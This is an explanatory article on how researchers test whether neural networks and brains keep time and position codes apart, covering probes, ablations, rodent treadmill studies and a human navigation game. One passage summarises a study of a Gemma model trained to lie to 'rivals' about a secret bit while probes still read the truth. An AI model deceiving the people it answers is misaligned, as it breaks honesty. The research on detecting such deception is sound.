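# Testing Whether a Neural Network Represents Time and Position Separately

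## What time and position representations are, and what it means to separate them

Artificial neural networks that play games, steer robots or read text often represent both time and position internally. A time code is activity that tracks elapsed time, steps taken or index in a sequence. A location code is activity that tracks where something is in a space, such as a spot in an arena, a column in a line of text or a region of an image. Neuroscientists find both in animal brains, and they developed many of the tests that researchers now apply to artificial networks. The tests are necessary because moving takes time, so time and position usually change together, and a signal for one can easily be mistaken for a signal for the other.

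### Networks and how researchers read them

A neural network is a large arithmetic function made of simple parts called units, or artificial neurons. For each input, every unit takes a numerical value called its activation. The list of activations at one stage of the computation is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A recurrent network takes its input one step at a time and feeds its activations from the previous step back in, so those activations hold its memory of the past. A transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to that vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the residual stream as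 a shared channel between the network's components.

Single units are often hard to interpret because one unit may respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also study directions in activation space. A feature is a direction they take to represent one property of the input, and a subspace is a small set of directions that together represent a variable. To find features without deciding in advance what to look for, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs the activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time.

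To use a probe, or decoder, the experimenter chooses a property in advance and trains a simple model to predict it from the activations. A linear probe for elapsed time computes $\hat{t} = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the vector of activations and training picks $w$ and $b$ to make the error small. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the rest of the network uses it, as Barez and colleagues stress. A flexible enough probe can also score well by exploiting noise. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and compare its accuracy with that on the real labels. To test whether the network uses the information, experimenters can ablate, or remove, a unit, feature or subspace and see what the network can no longer do. Neuroscientists call this a lesion.

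### Place cells, time cells and ramping cells

The biological vocabulary comes mostly from the hippocampus, a brain structure that matters for memory and navigation. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported cells in the rat hippocampus that fired when the animal was in a particular part of a platform. These are place cells. A plot of a place cell's average activity against location, its tuning curve, has a bump at the preferred spot. A time cell has the same kind of bump with elapsed time on the axis. It might fire four seconds after some starting event, to take an example from O’Keefe and Krupic (2021), in *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?*

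A ramping cell's activity rises or falls steadily through an interval instead of forming a bump. *Neuronal Code for Episodic Time in the Lateral Entorhinal Cortex* describes recordings from a region beside the hippocampus in rats that made twelve visits, of about four minutes each, to two boxes with different wall colours. About 20% of the neurons ramped, and their firing depended only slightly on which box the rat was in or where in the box it stood. That is good evidence against a hidden location code. But in many timing tasks, the animal's expectation of a reward or its preparation to move also builds up over time, and *Timing as an intrinsic property of neural networks* warns that a ramp may reflect either of those. The shape of the ramp also doesn't show which variable the cell encodes. *Time or distance encoding by hippocampal neurons via heterogeneous ramping rates* (Heldman, Pang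 and colleagues, 2025) reports ramping cells in mice that encode elapsed time or distance travelled.

Remapping is a change in what a cell or unit responds to when the environment or task changes. In a new box, a place cell may stop firing or fire in a different spot. Similarly, when experimenters lengthen a delay, some time cells stop firing, others fire at a different moment, and previously silent cells start firing. *An event map of memory space in the hippocampus* calls this "retiming".

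O'Keefe and Krupic doubt that time cells represent only time. They suspect that many are "time-in-place" cells, which fire at a given moment only in a given location. To check this, researchers would have to record the same cells while an animal runs on wheels in different parts of a maze or room. As of 2021, O'Keefe and Krupic knew of nobody who had done this.

### Two meanings of "position"

Machine learning researchers often use "position" for a token's number counted from the start of the input, which is more clearly called its sequence index. In neuroscience and ordinary speech, position means location in a space. Sequence index behaves like time because it goes up by one at each step, whereas a location can stay the same, reverse or repeat. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) proposes the "Token-Time Hypothesis", that language models treat tokens as units of time and infer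 from a text's length how much real time has passed. Whether or not this hypothesis is right, a unit that tracks sequence index has a time code, even if the paper reporting it uses the word "position".

Some cases are hard to class as either time or position. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, for each of three distances: a token's distance from the start of the input, from the last newline and from the last full stop. Distance from the start of the input is just the sequence index. Distance from the last newline is harder to class, because a clock that restarts at every newline and a location measured from the left edge of a line can take the same values.

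The distances are also correlated with each other, because newlines and full stops tend to occur together. Features that correlated strongly with one distance therefore correlated strongly with the other, so correlation alone could not show what a feature tracked. Adding extra formatting newlines to the text helped. The paragraph features did not respond to them, which suggests that these features track real paragraph breaks, for which the newline was only a proxy.

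### The corridor confound

The basic problem fits in a corridor. An agent starts on square 0 and always walks one square per step, so after $t$ steps it stands on square $x = t$. Suppose that some unit has activation

$$r = \alpha t + \beta x,$$

where $\alpha$ is how strongly the unit follows steps and $\beta$ how strongly it follows squares. On every walk, $r = (\alpha + \beta)t = (\alpha + \beta)x$. The recordings fix the sum $\alpha + \beta$ and nothing else. A pure step counter ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$) and a pure location unit ($\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1$) produce identical numbers, and a probe that reads the step from either one reads the square equally well. Bumps are no better than ramps here. A unit that peaks at step 5 also peaks on square 5, and the experimenter can call it a time cell or a place cell with equal justice.

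To separate time from position, the agent has to break the match between step number and square. Recording more walks of the same kind doesn't help. If the agent stops on square 4 for three steps, then at step 7 the step counter reads 7 and the location unit still reads 4. Starting from different squares also works, and so does changing speed, which is why experimenters put rats on treadmills. The break has to be large enough to weaken the correlation between steps and squares. If the agent pauses on only one walk in fifty, the two still correlate almost perfectly, and a probe that mixes them up loses very little accuracy.

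Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied the same problem with a different pair of variables and called it "perfect aliasing". In the experiment, a language model receives a secret bit, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a "truth probe" and an "answer probe" trained only on ally trials are fitted to the same data and are the same probe.

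Jayabahu scored probes by the chance that they rank a random trial with bit 1 above a random trial with bit 0, so guessing gives 0.5. In a Gemma-2-9B model trained to deceive rivals, the probe trained on ally trials scored 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer. Probes trained on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the model had not hidden or discarded the truth. (These probes also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole gain.) In another model, two probes that were both perfect on held-out ally trials scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. Likewise, high accuracy on new corridor walks doesn't show whether a probe reads steps or squares.

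### Four grades of dissociation

Two codes are dissociable if some stated test can separate them. For time and location there are four grades of test:

1. Decoding: a probe can read the time while location stays fixed, and the location while time stays fixed.
2. Carrier: different units, or subspaces nearly at right angles, carry the two variables.
3. Response to a change of task: a new environment or rule affects the two codes differently.
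4. Causal effect: removing or altering one code leaves intact the behaviour that depends on the other.

A network can pass one grade of separation and fail the next. For example, a network might have two units, $r_1 = t + x$ and $r_2 = t + 0.8x$, where $t$ is time and $x$ is location. A linear probe recovers both variables exactly, since $x = 5(r_1 - r_2)$ and $t = r_1 - x$, so the network passes the decoding test. But both units carry both variables. Changes in time move activity along the direction $(1, 1)$, and changes in location move it along $(1, 0.8)$, about six degrees away. Removing the time direction would therefore shrink the location signal to roughly a ninth of its size.

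Bi and Zhou (2019), in *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models*, found a much cleaner separation in recurrent networks trained on timing tasks, with temporal and non-temporal information in orthogonal subspaces. However, directions in a large network are often nearly orthogonal by chance. Two directions picked at random in a space of 768 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Orthogonality is stronger evidence of separation if a probe also fails to find location in the time subspace and time in the location subspace. As further evidence, Bi and Zhou found that the network's activity followed nearly parallel paths over time, whatever the non-temporal information was.

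A change of task can separate two codes even when the same cells carry both. O'Keefe and Krupic describe an experiment in which mice ran four laps of a square track for each reward, and some place cells fired more on a particular lap. When the mice moved to a circular track, the place fields remapped, but 38% of the cells with strong lap responses still marked the same lap. Blocking input from the medial entorhinal cortex, another neighbouring region, shifted the preferred lap but left the place field unchanged. This is the pattern one would hope to see if the codes are separable, and a timed navigation game gives a similar remapping test in people. In the mice, however, an average of only about 8 of 179 place cells per animal marked each lap after the first, and O'Keefe and Krupic point out that firing on the first lap may just reflect the reward.

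None of this shows what a network does with the signals. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each as a token, to count objects. They then copied activations from one image's run into another's to see whether the answer changed. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from an object's patch with over 90% accuracy, yet copying that patch's activation had no effect. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly, but copying one object's activation from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. How well a probe can decode a signal therefore does not reliably show how much the signal affects the network's answer.

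*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap for features in a language model. Ablating the features that mattered to both a true/false probe and the model's computation flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe.

The usual way to remove a probe's direction is to subtract the activation's component along it, $h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\hat{w}$, where $\hat{w}$ is the direction scaled to length one. If behaviour then stays the same, either the network never used the information or it held another copy elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". A more thorough procedure is to train a new probe after each removal and remove its direction too, until a linear probe can no longer find the information.

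Because null results are such weak evidence, a convincing causal test has to remove each code in turn. Removing the time code should impair timing but not navigation, and removing the location code should do the opposite. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) provides something close to half of such a test, with family roles in place of locations. The study gave language models short texts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", where a name's place in the family corresponds to its place in the text. Scrambling the models' signals for sequence index barely changed their answers about who was related to whom. The matching half would apply the same scrambling to a question that depends on sequence index, such as which name comes third, and ought to ruin the answer.

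### What a wrong label costs

Interpretability researchers, who study what networks compute internally, want to put features to practical use. Barez and colleagues describe monitors that raise an alarm when an unexpected feature becomes active, and edits that suppress a feature to change behaviour. Both depend on correctly identifying what the feature represents. Suppose that a warehouse robot's operators find a feature that is high whenever the robot is near the loading dock, and connect it to an alarm. If the robot always took the same route at the same speed while they were looking, the feature may only count time steps. In that case, the alarm will go off too early when the robot has to wait for a forklift, and if the robot takes a short cut, it will reach the dock without setting off the alarm. An engineer who suppresses the feature to keep the robot away from the dock may damage its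 timing instead.

Sparse autoencoders can make this worse because they are trained to use few features at once, which favors combining things that occur together into one feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a single feature for "red triangle" instead of separate features for red and triangle. An autoencoder trained on corridor walks could likewise learn one feature for "step 5 on square 5", even if the network represents time and position separately.

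## Rats on a treadmill: elapsed time against distance run

Researchers first reported time cells in rats running in a wheel at whatever speed the rats chose. If a rat keeps a steady pace, elapsed time and distance run increase together, as time and squares do for the agent in the corridor. In 2013 Benjamin Kraus and colleagues at Boston University published an experiment that separates time from distance by changing the rat's speed.

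*Time and distance coding by the hippocampus and medical entorhinal cortex* (Kraus, 2013) describes an experiment in which six rats learned to run on a treadmill built into the central stem of a figure-8 maze. A rat got a little water at a port by the treadmill before the belt started and more when the belt stopped, so it kept its snout at the port and ran in place. Kraus calls this "clamping" the rat's behaviour and location. The experimenters set the belt to a random speed between 35 and 49 cm/s for each run, and a session had between 31 and 57 runs.

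The rat stays in one place on the treadmill, so an ordinary place cell should fire throughout the run or not at all. A cell that fires only at one point in the run must depend on something else, such as the time since the belt started or the distance run. No landmarks go past, so the rat can track distance only by adding up its own movements, which neuroscientists call path integration.

Suppose a cell fires 8 seconds into a run at 35 cm/s, when the rat has covered 280 cm. If the cell follows time, then at 49 cm/s it will again fire at 8 seconds, when the rat has covered 392 cm. If it follows distance, it will fire at 280 cm, after about 5.7 seconds. The two predicted firing times differ by 2.3 seconds, which is easy to see. For a cell that fires 1 second into the slow run, however, the difference is only 0.3 seconds, and ordinary variation in firing could hide it.

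A 40% range of speeds also separates time from distance only weakly. If the speeds are spread evenly over the range and all runs last equally long, time and distance still have a correlation of about 0.98 across all the moments of a session. A regression that pools those moments has little independent variation for distinguishing the two. Comparing when a single cell fires on slow and fast runs, as in the example, is a better test.

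Most of the cells followed both time and distance to some extent, but O'Keefe and Krupic describe cells at each end of the range that followed only one. They also point out that Kraus's team didn't test the cells at other locations, so the time cells may still be "time-in-place" cells. Running on a treadmill may also differ from running over ground. On ordinary tracks, the frequency of theta, a rhythm in the hippocampus, rises with running speed, but early treadmill studies didn't find this relationship.

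*Time cell sequences during delay intervals are not dependent on brain state* (2025) reports an extreme change of speed, in which rats waited for 10 or 30 seconds with the treadmill on or off. In every condition, between 9% and 12% of cells fired during a limited part of the delay. With the belt off there was no treadmill distance to track, so running distance can't explain the firing in those delays. But the percentages alone don't show that the same cells kept time with the treadmill on and off.

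### How the reward rule changed the labels

Kraus's team had used two kinds of session. In fixed-time sessions the belt stopped after the same number of seconds on every run, however far the rat had gone, and in fixed-distance sessions it stopped after the same number of centimetres. Abramson, Kraus and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the recordings in *Flexible coding of time or distance in hippocampal cells* to see whether the kind of session affected what the cells encoded.

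They gave each cell a score, the CellType index. For run $i$, let $V_i$ be the belt speed, $T_i$ the time at which the cell starts firing and $S_i$ the distance the rat has run by then. $\bar{T}$ and $\bar{S}$ are the averages of $T_i$ and $S_i$ over the session. With the units made consistent, the index is

$$\text{CellType} = \frac{E_S - E_T}{E_S + E_T}, \qquad E_T = \sum_i (T_i - \bar{T})^2, \qquad E_S = \sum_i \left(\frac{S_i - \bar{S}}{V_i}\right)^2.$$

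$E_T$ measures how much the firing time varies from run to run. $E_S$ measures how much the firing distance varies, divided by speed to convert centimetres into seconds so the two are comparable. The denominator keeps the index between −1 and +1. The index is +1 for a perfect time cell, which fires at the same moment in every run ($E_T = 0$), and −1 for a perfect distance cell ($E_S = 0$). Abramson and colleagues called every cell above zero a time cell and every cell below zero a distance cell.

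The published formula has $V_i(S_i - \bar{S})^2$ in place of the squared fraction. Multiplying by speed is supposed to match the units, but it doesn't. If the formula were used as printed, switching from centimetres to metres could reclassify a time cell as a distance cell. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula, because mismatched units in the analysis itself would have put nearly all the cells in one category.

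Even with the correct units, the index labels every cell as either a time cell or a distance cell, including cells that follow both variables. For example, a cell that fires at 8 seconds at 35 cm/s and at 6.9 seconds at 49 cm/s is halfway between the time and distance predictions, but it scores about +0.2 and is labelled a "time cell". Abramson and colleagues also tried two measures that leave some cells unlabelled, and both gave similar proportions of time and distance cells.

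A journal reviewer objected to using the start of firing, which depends on a few early spikes and so is sensitive to noise. Abramson and colleagues replied that the end of a run can cut a burst of firing short and move its apparent peak. They repeated the analysis with peaks and got comparable results.

Of 930 recorded cells, 679 fired strongly enough on enough runs to analyse:

| Session | Distance cells | Time cells |
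|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance | 298 of 444 (67%) | 146 of 444 (33%) |
| Fixed time | 76 of 235 (32%) | 159 of 235 (68%) |

The association was statistically significant in five of the six rats. Abramson and colleagues also shuffled the session labels 1,000 times, and the real association was unusually strong compared with the shuffled data. This check is useful because cells recorded in the same session are not independent evidence. But the table compares populations, so it doesn't show any individual cell changing from a time cell to a distance cell.

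A cell's label therefore depended partly on which variable predicted the water. The label also gives little information about what the cell does elsewhere, since many of the treadmill cells had preferred places in the rest of the maze. A label based on one variable would also leave out part of what grid cells do. They fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal explores, and in *During running in place, grid cells integrate elapsed time and distance run*, Kraus, Brandon and colleagues (2015) concluded from treadmill recordings that they integrate both variables.

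### Flexible coding or progress towards reward

Abramson and colleagues interpret the result as flexible coding, in which the hippocampus devotes more cells to whichever variable matters for the reward. A simpler possibility is that many of the cells encode progress towards the water in both kinds of session. For example, if every run lasts 16 seconds, a cell that fires halfway through the run fires at 8 seconds whatever the speed, and counts as a time cell on the index. If every run covers 560 cm, the same cell fires at 280 cm whatever the speed, and counts as a distance cell even though it still encodes progress.

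Abramson and colleagues acknowledge that time in one kind of session and distance in the other could both predict progress towards the reward. The first version of their paper went further and had "predictive coding" in its title. They removed the term after the reviewers asked them to either define it and support it with more analysis or drop it.

Progress can't explain everything in the table. A progress cell must look like a time cell in fixed-time sessions, yet 76 cells in those sessions looked like distance cells. Some of them may be misclassified, but a third of the population is a lot to attribute to noise.

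Further evidence comes from mice that ran in the dark and, as Heldman and colleagues note, received no reward. O'Keefe and Krupic describe sequences of active cells that followed distance in 14 of 28 sessions, duration in 3 and a mixture in 11. The same cells could switch between distance and duration from one day to the next, and because there was no reward, they can't have been coding progress towards one. However, these sequences could repeat several times within one run, so they may not be the same phenomenon as the activity of the treadmill cells.

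Other experiments make it more plausible that cells track progress through the wait. The most direct test is to change the length of the wait. If it doubles, a cell that tracks seconds should still fire after the same number of seconds, and a cell that tracks progress should fire twice as late. O'Keefe and Krupic report an experiment of this kind, in which rats waited in a compartment between smelling an object and choosing whether to dig in a scented pot. When the wait got longer, 37% of the cells still fired after the same number of seconds and 63% fired proportionally later.

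In *Hippocampal time cell dynamics evolve with learning to reflect cognitive demands*, Bigus, Bowler and colleagues (2025) found that the task can affect this too. Mice smelled an odour twice, once for 2 seconds and once for 5, in either order and with a 3-second gap, so the second smell began at 5 seconds in some trials and at 8 in others. Late in the first phase of training, when a mouse only had to lick after the second smell, the same cells tended to fire at matching stages of both kinds of trial. This tendency weakened once the mice had to pay attention to the durations. However, the start of a smell is itself a cue, and a rat halfway through a treadmill run has no such cue.

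Progress probably accounts for some of the shift that Abramson and colleagues found. To measure how much, an experiment would have to vary the length of the run within a session as well as the speed.

### Why ramps are harder to label

The cells in the treadmill studies each fire at a particular moment, and the test is whether that moment shifts. Heldman and colleagues found that most of the task-related activity in their mice was not confined to a particular moment. The mice ran with their heads fixed in front of screens that stayed grey for 180 cm, and then had to lick in an unmarked zone to get water. About 9% of the cells fired at a consistent point in the run, whereas about 56% belonged to one of two ramping groups. Activity in "PyrUp" cells (37%) jumped when the mouse set off and then declined at a rate that varied from cell to cell. Activity in "PyrDown" cells (19%) dropped at the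 start and then climbed.

The differences in decay rate are useful because they make the ratio between the cells' activity change predictably. Suppose two PyrUp cells start at the same level and decay exponentially, one with a time constant of 1 second and the other with a time constant of 3 seconds. After $t$ seconds, the cell that decays more slowly is firing $e^{2t/3}$ times as fast as the other, which is about 7 times as fast at 3 seconds. The ratio gives the elapsed time even if something scales both cells' activity by the same factor. But if the cells decay with distance instead, the same ratio gives the distance.

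Comparing slow and fast runs can also help show whether a ramping cell follows time or distance, but a ramp has only a slope and a level to compare. If a cell's rate starts at 10 spikes per second and falls by 1 every second when the mouse runs at 35 cm/s, a ramp that follows distance should fall by 1.4 every second at 49 cm/s. But a ramp that follows time would also fall by 1.4 every second if the cell's activity were 40% higher at the faster speed. Only the starting rate would differ, at 14 spikes per second instead of 10. A peak avoids this ambiguity because the same 40% increase makes it taller without moving it.

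Heldman and colleagues used a regression to estimate the separate contributions of time and distance, and found that each influenced about half of the cells. Time significantly influenced 49.2% of PyrUp cells and distance 50.5%. For PyrDown cells, the figures were 49.7% and 49.5%. The mice chose their own speed and kept it much the same from trial to trial, so the similar percentages may reflect their steady running as much as what the cells encode.

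Two further comparisons somewhat favor time over distance. PyrUp activity followed almost the same course during the first three seconds of faster trials (above 45 cm/s) and slower ones (35 to 45 cm/s), whereas a ramp that tracked distance should have fallen sooner in the faster trials. The difference in speed was small, so this is weak evidence. In a separate task, mice sat still and waited 4 seconds, and the proportions of PyrUp and PyrDown cells were again about 37% and 19%. The ramps in this task can't have tracked distance, but this doesn't rule out distance tracking in running mice.

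Heldman and colleagues also silenced one class of inhibitory cells in the circuit for the first 3 seconds of a run, which weakened the PyrUp response. In a separate group of mice, the same intervention raised licking in the first 100 cm from 0.008 to 0.055 licks per centimetre. This is good evidence that the circuit helps the mouse judge when to lick. It doesn't show whether the circuit tracks time or distance, because misjudging either could make the mouse lick too early.

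### Varying speed in an artificial network

An experimenter can run the equivalent test on an artificial agent by varying how far its location changes per step, and can go well beyond the rats' 40%. If each walk has a constant speed, drawn uniformly from zero to two squares per step, the correlation between steps and squares falls from 1 to about 0.65. If the agent is equally likely to walk backwards or forwards at each speed, the correlation falls to zero. For a unit whose activity peaks, the experimenter can then compute a version of the CellType index with steps in place of seconds, excluding walks at zero speed because the distance term divides by speed. For a unit whose activity ramps, the regression should include speed as a third variable, so that a change in overall activity isn't mistaken for a distance code.

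Varying speed isn't enough if every episode ends at the same square, because a unit that tracks progress towards the goal will then look like a location code at any speed. The length of the route has to vary too. With a network, the experimenter can stop training and run the same units through episodes that end after a fixed number of steps and episodes that end after a fixed number of squares. This would show directly whether a single unit's classification changes between the two kinds of episode, which the rat recordings could not show.

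## People in a timed navigation game: the remapping test

Kraus kept a rat in one place on a treadmill and varied its speed. Schonhaut, Aghajan and colleagues (2022), in *A neural code for spatiotemporal context*, instead let people move freely through a virtual mine in a computer game, and tested whether the time code and the location code changed together when the task changed. Between two tasks in the same mine, the neurons that tracked time mostly changed their tuning, while the neurons that tracked place mostly kept theirs.

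*Cell Reports* published the final version, *A neural code for time and space in the human brain*, on October 30, 2023, according to UCLA Health's *Sets of neurons work in sync to track ‘time’ and ‘place’*. This version has the same ten patients and main finding as the preprint, which is the source of the detailed counts.

### The Goldmine game

The players had drug-resistant epilepsy, and their doctors had implanted electrodes in their brains for clinical reasons. Over 12 sessions, Schonhaut and colleagues recorded 457 neurons, mostly in the hippocampus, the regions around it and the medial prefrontal cortex.

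Each session had 36 trials. In each trial, the player waited 10 seconds at the mine's base, looking at a still picture of a door, and then had 30 seconds to search for gold at random spots in the mine. After going back to the base, the player waited another 10 seconds in front of the same picture, then had 30 seconds to return to the remembered spots and dig for the gold, which was now invisible. On average, players dug up 54% of the gold they had found.

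To stop players from taking the same route every time, the game opened only one of three doors out of the base on each trial (left, right or centre). This kept the correlations between periods of time and regions of the mine below 0.2, except at the start, since every search and every dig began at the base.

The doors didn't separate time from distance or progress. The player's character always moved at 4 metres per second, so distance travelled increased steadily with time unless the player stopped. Searches and digs also lasted exactly 30 seconds, and players knew this, so a neuron that tracks progress would look like a time cell, as in the fixed-time treadmill sessions.

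### One regression for time, place and task

For each neuron, Schonhaut and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts $n$, the number of spikes in half a second:

$$n = \mu + T_i + P_j + K_k + (TK)_{ik} + (PK)_{jk} + (TP)_{ij} + \varepsilon$$

Here $i$ is one of ten 3-second periods, $j$ is one of twelve regions of the mine, $k$ is the task (search or dig), $\mu$ is a baseline and $\varepsilon$ is noise. $T_i$, $P_j$ and $K_k$ are the main effects of time, place and task. The other terms are interactions. $(TK)_{ik}$ describes how the neuron's time tuning differs between the tasks, $(PK)_{jk}$ does the same for its place tuning, and $(TP)_{ij}$ describes how its response to a place depends on when the player gets there.

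A neuron that fires 9 seconds into both the search and the dig has a main effect of time and no interaction with task, which indicates a stable time code. If it fires 9 seconds into the search but 21 seconds into the dig, its time tuning has remapped, and the regression has to include an interaction between time and task to capture the change. The same test distinguishes stable from remapped place tuning.

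To test a term, Schonhaut and colleagues refitted the regression without it and calculated how much worse the fit became:

$$LR = 2\ln\frac{L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{reduced}}}$$

where $L$ is the likelihood of the data under each model. Removing a term nearly always makes the fit a little worse, so the question is how large $LR$ would be by chance. The usual formulas for this assume that the observations are independent. But a neuron that is firing fast now will probably still be firing fast half a second later, so those formulas would produce too many false positives.

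A shift test, described in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020), avoids this problem. The experimenter slides one series along in time and compares the association in the shifted data with that in the real data. Schonhaut and colleagues used a circular shift, which might, for example, move all the spikes in one search 7 seconds later and wrap the last 7 seconds round to the beginning. This breaks the link with time and place but keeps the rhythm of the firing almost intact. They repeated this 1,000 times per neuron, with random shifts and shuffled task labels, and counted a term as significant if its real $LR$ was in roughly the top 5%.

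Circular shifts can fail on short recordings. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) points out that a small shift barely changes a slowly varying signal, and that a recording of less than a few minutes is too short for enough independent shifts. A search in Goldmine lasts only 30 seconds, but each of the 72 searches and digs in a session got its own random shift, so the problem is probably not serious there. It would be serious for an experimenter who applied the method to a single short run of a network.

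### What changed between searching and digging

With a 5% threshold, about 23 of the 457 neurons should pass each test by chance.

| Term | Significant neurons | Above chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 23 (5%) | No |
| Time × task | 64 (14%) | Yes |
| Place | 60 (13%) | Yes |
| Place × task | 25 (6%) | No |
| Place × time | 43 (9%) | Yes |
| Task | 59 (13%) | Yes |

So time tuning appeared mainly as an interaction with task, and place tuning mainly as a main effect. The results were similar when the regression also included head direction, movement, visible objects and the times when players dug.

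Schonhaut and colleagues then correlated each neuron's tuning curve from the searches with its curve from the digs. For the 85 neurons with a main effect of time or a time × task interaction, the average correlation between time tuning curves was 0.0. For the 82 neurons with the equivalent place effects, the average correlation between place tuning curves was 0.31.

Schonhaut and colleagues also trained classifiers to read the time from the whole set of neurons. Within one task, the classifiers had an average error of 3.8 seconds, compared with 10.1 seconds for chance. But when a classifier used the time-tuned neurons from one task to predict time in the other, it did no better than chance. They call the two time codes "orthogonal", but this result doesn't support that claim, because a decoder can also fail to transfer between codes that are not at right angles. They didn't report the same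 cross-task test for place, so the decoding results don't allow a comparison between time and place.

The two 10-second delays show that a time code can carry over from one period to another. During the delays, 99 neurons had a main effect of time, and only 26, about the number expected by chance, had time tuning that differed between the two delays. Classifiers trained on one delay decoded time in the other about as well as in their own. Another 70 neurons fired at a different overall rate in the two delays. One of them was almost silent in all 36 first delays and fired in bursts throughout the second ones. The population could therefore distinguish the delays without changing its time code. However, the delays looked identical and required nothing of the player, so they differed from each other much less than searching differed from digging. Classifiers trained on the delays failed to decode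 time during navigation.

### How the choice of neurons affects the correlations

The tuning correlations look like independent confirmation of the counts, but they partly follow from how the team chose the neurons. Let $m$ be the average of a neuron's two tuning curves and $d$ half the difference between them, so that the search curve is $m + d$ and the dig curve is $m - d$. Then

$$\text{Cov}(m + d,\ m - d) = \text{Var}(m) - \text{Var}(d).$$

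The main-effect test picks neurons whose $m$ varies a lot, which makes a positive correlation more likely, while the interaction test picks neurons whose $d$ varies a lot, which makes a negative correlation more likely. Of the 85 time neurons, 64 had the interaction, whereas of the 82 place neurons, 60 had the main effect.

A rough calculation gives the size of the bias. If all the tuning is noise, equally strong in every bin, and each test picks out the top 5% of neurons, then the neurons that pass the main-effect test will have an average correlation between tasks of about +0.4, and those that pass the interaction test about −0.4. With the Goldmine proportions, the average would be about −0.2 for time and nearly +0.2 for place. The gap would be about 0.35, close to the observed gap of 0.31. The proportions may reflect real remapping, but the correlations add little evidence beyond that.

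Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call this kind of problem circular analysis and recommend using separate data for selection and testing. In Goldmine, one could choose neurons using the odd-numbered trials and correlate their tuning curves on the even-numbered ones. The cross-task classifiers have a similar problem, since many of their neurons were selected because their time tuning differed between tasks.

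The counts don't depend on this selection, but they are odd. If a neuron fires 9 seconds into the search and is flat during the dig, then $m$ and $d$ both have a bump of half the original height, so such neurons should show main effects as often as interactions. The same is true on average if the two tuning curves are unrelated. Schonhaut and colleagues describe most of the remapping neurons this way, yet the number with a main effect of time was at chance, and only two neurons had both effects (64 + 23 − 85). Time tuning that reversed between tasks would explain this, but it should also have pushed the average correlation well below zero. The way the regression coded the two tasks might explain some of the discrepancy. The team has published its code and offers its data on request, so other researchers could check this.

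### Whether time and place really differ

The time × task count was significant and the place × task count wasn't, but this doesn't show that time remapped and place didn't. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn against this inference because two similar effects can easily fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold, so the effects need to be compared directly. Schonhaut and colleagues did this only for the tuning correlations, where the difference was significant (p < 0.0001) but the selection problem applies.

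A gap as large as 64 against 25 would be very unlikely to arise by chance if every neuron were an independent observation. But a person's habits in the game affect all the neurons recorded from that person, and two of the ten patients supplied 168 of the 457 neurons. A better test would calculate the gap for each patient and check whether its sign is consistent across patients.

A count at chance level also doesn't show that place tuning stayed the same. To support a claim of no change, researchers can use an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is reliably smaller than some limit. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) used one in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, a study of nine epilepsy patients who learned two stories about the same person or place. Of 33 neurons that responded to a particular person or place, only one responded differently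 in the two stories. For at least 95% of the cases without a significant difference, the test supported the conclusion that the responses were the same.

Similarly, an average correlation of 0.31 for place is hard to interpret without knowing how high it could have been. Noise lowers the correlation between two tuning curves even if the neuron's tuning never changes. Correlating half of the searches with the other half would give a ceiling for comparison. If the ceiling were 0.35, place tuning would have been almost perfectly stable, but if it were 0.8, the place cells would have changed substantially too.

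### Two codes, or one code that depends on context

Even if the difference is real, it might reflect the game more than a general difference between time and place. Players had to return in the dig to the locations they had found in the search, so it helped to represent each place the same way in both tasks. They had no such reason to connect the tenth second of the search with the tenth second of the dig. Schonhaut and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that other conditions could reverse the result, with time cells staying stable and place cells remapping.

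Experiments on mice make this plausible. Bigus and colleagues found that time cells responded more similarly to two kinds of trial when the mice didn't have to tell them apart. Tarcsay, Masala and colleagues (2025), in *The relevance of context in memory tasks*, found a smaller effect of the same kind in place cells. Their mice foraged in an eight-sided arena with lights on the walls. In one task, the position of the lights determined which port gave a reward. In the other, the same port gave the reward wherever the lights were. Among mice that learned the second task first, the median correlation between place maps under the two light patterns was 0.69 in that task and 0.64 in the other. Among mice that learned the tasks in the opposite order, it was 0.64 in both. So place codes also respond to context, and how much they do depends on the animal's training history.

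A single code for the player's situation, which groups together whatever the game makes it useful to treat alike, could therefore explain the Goldmine results. If reversing the game's demands made place tuning remap while time tuning stayed stable, that would show that each can change without the other and strengthen the case for calling them dissociable. It would also show that remapping isn't a fixed property of time cells.

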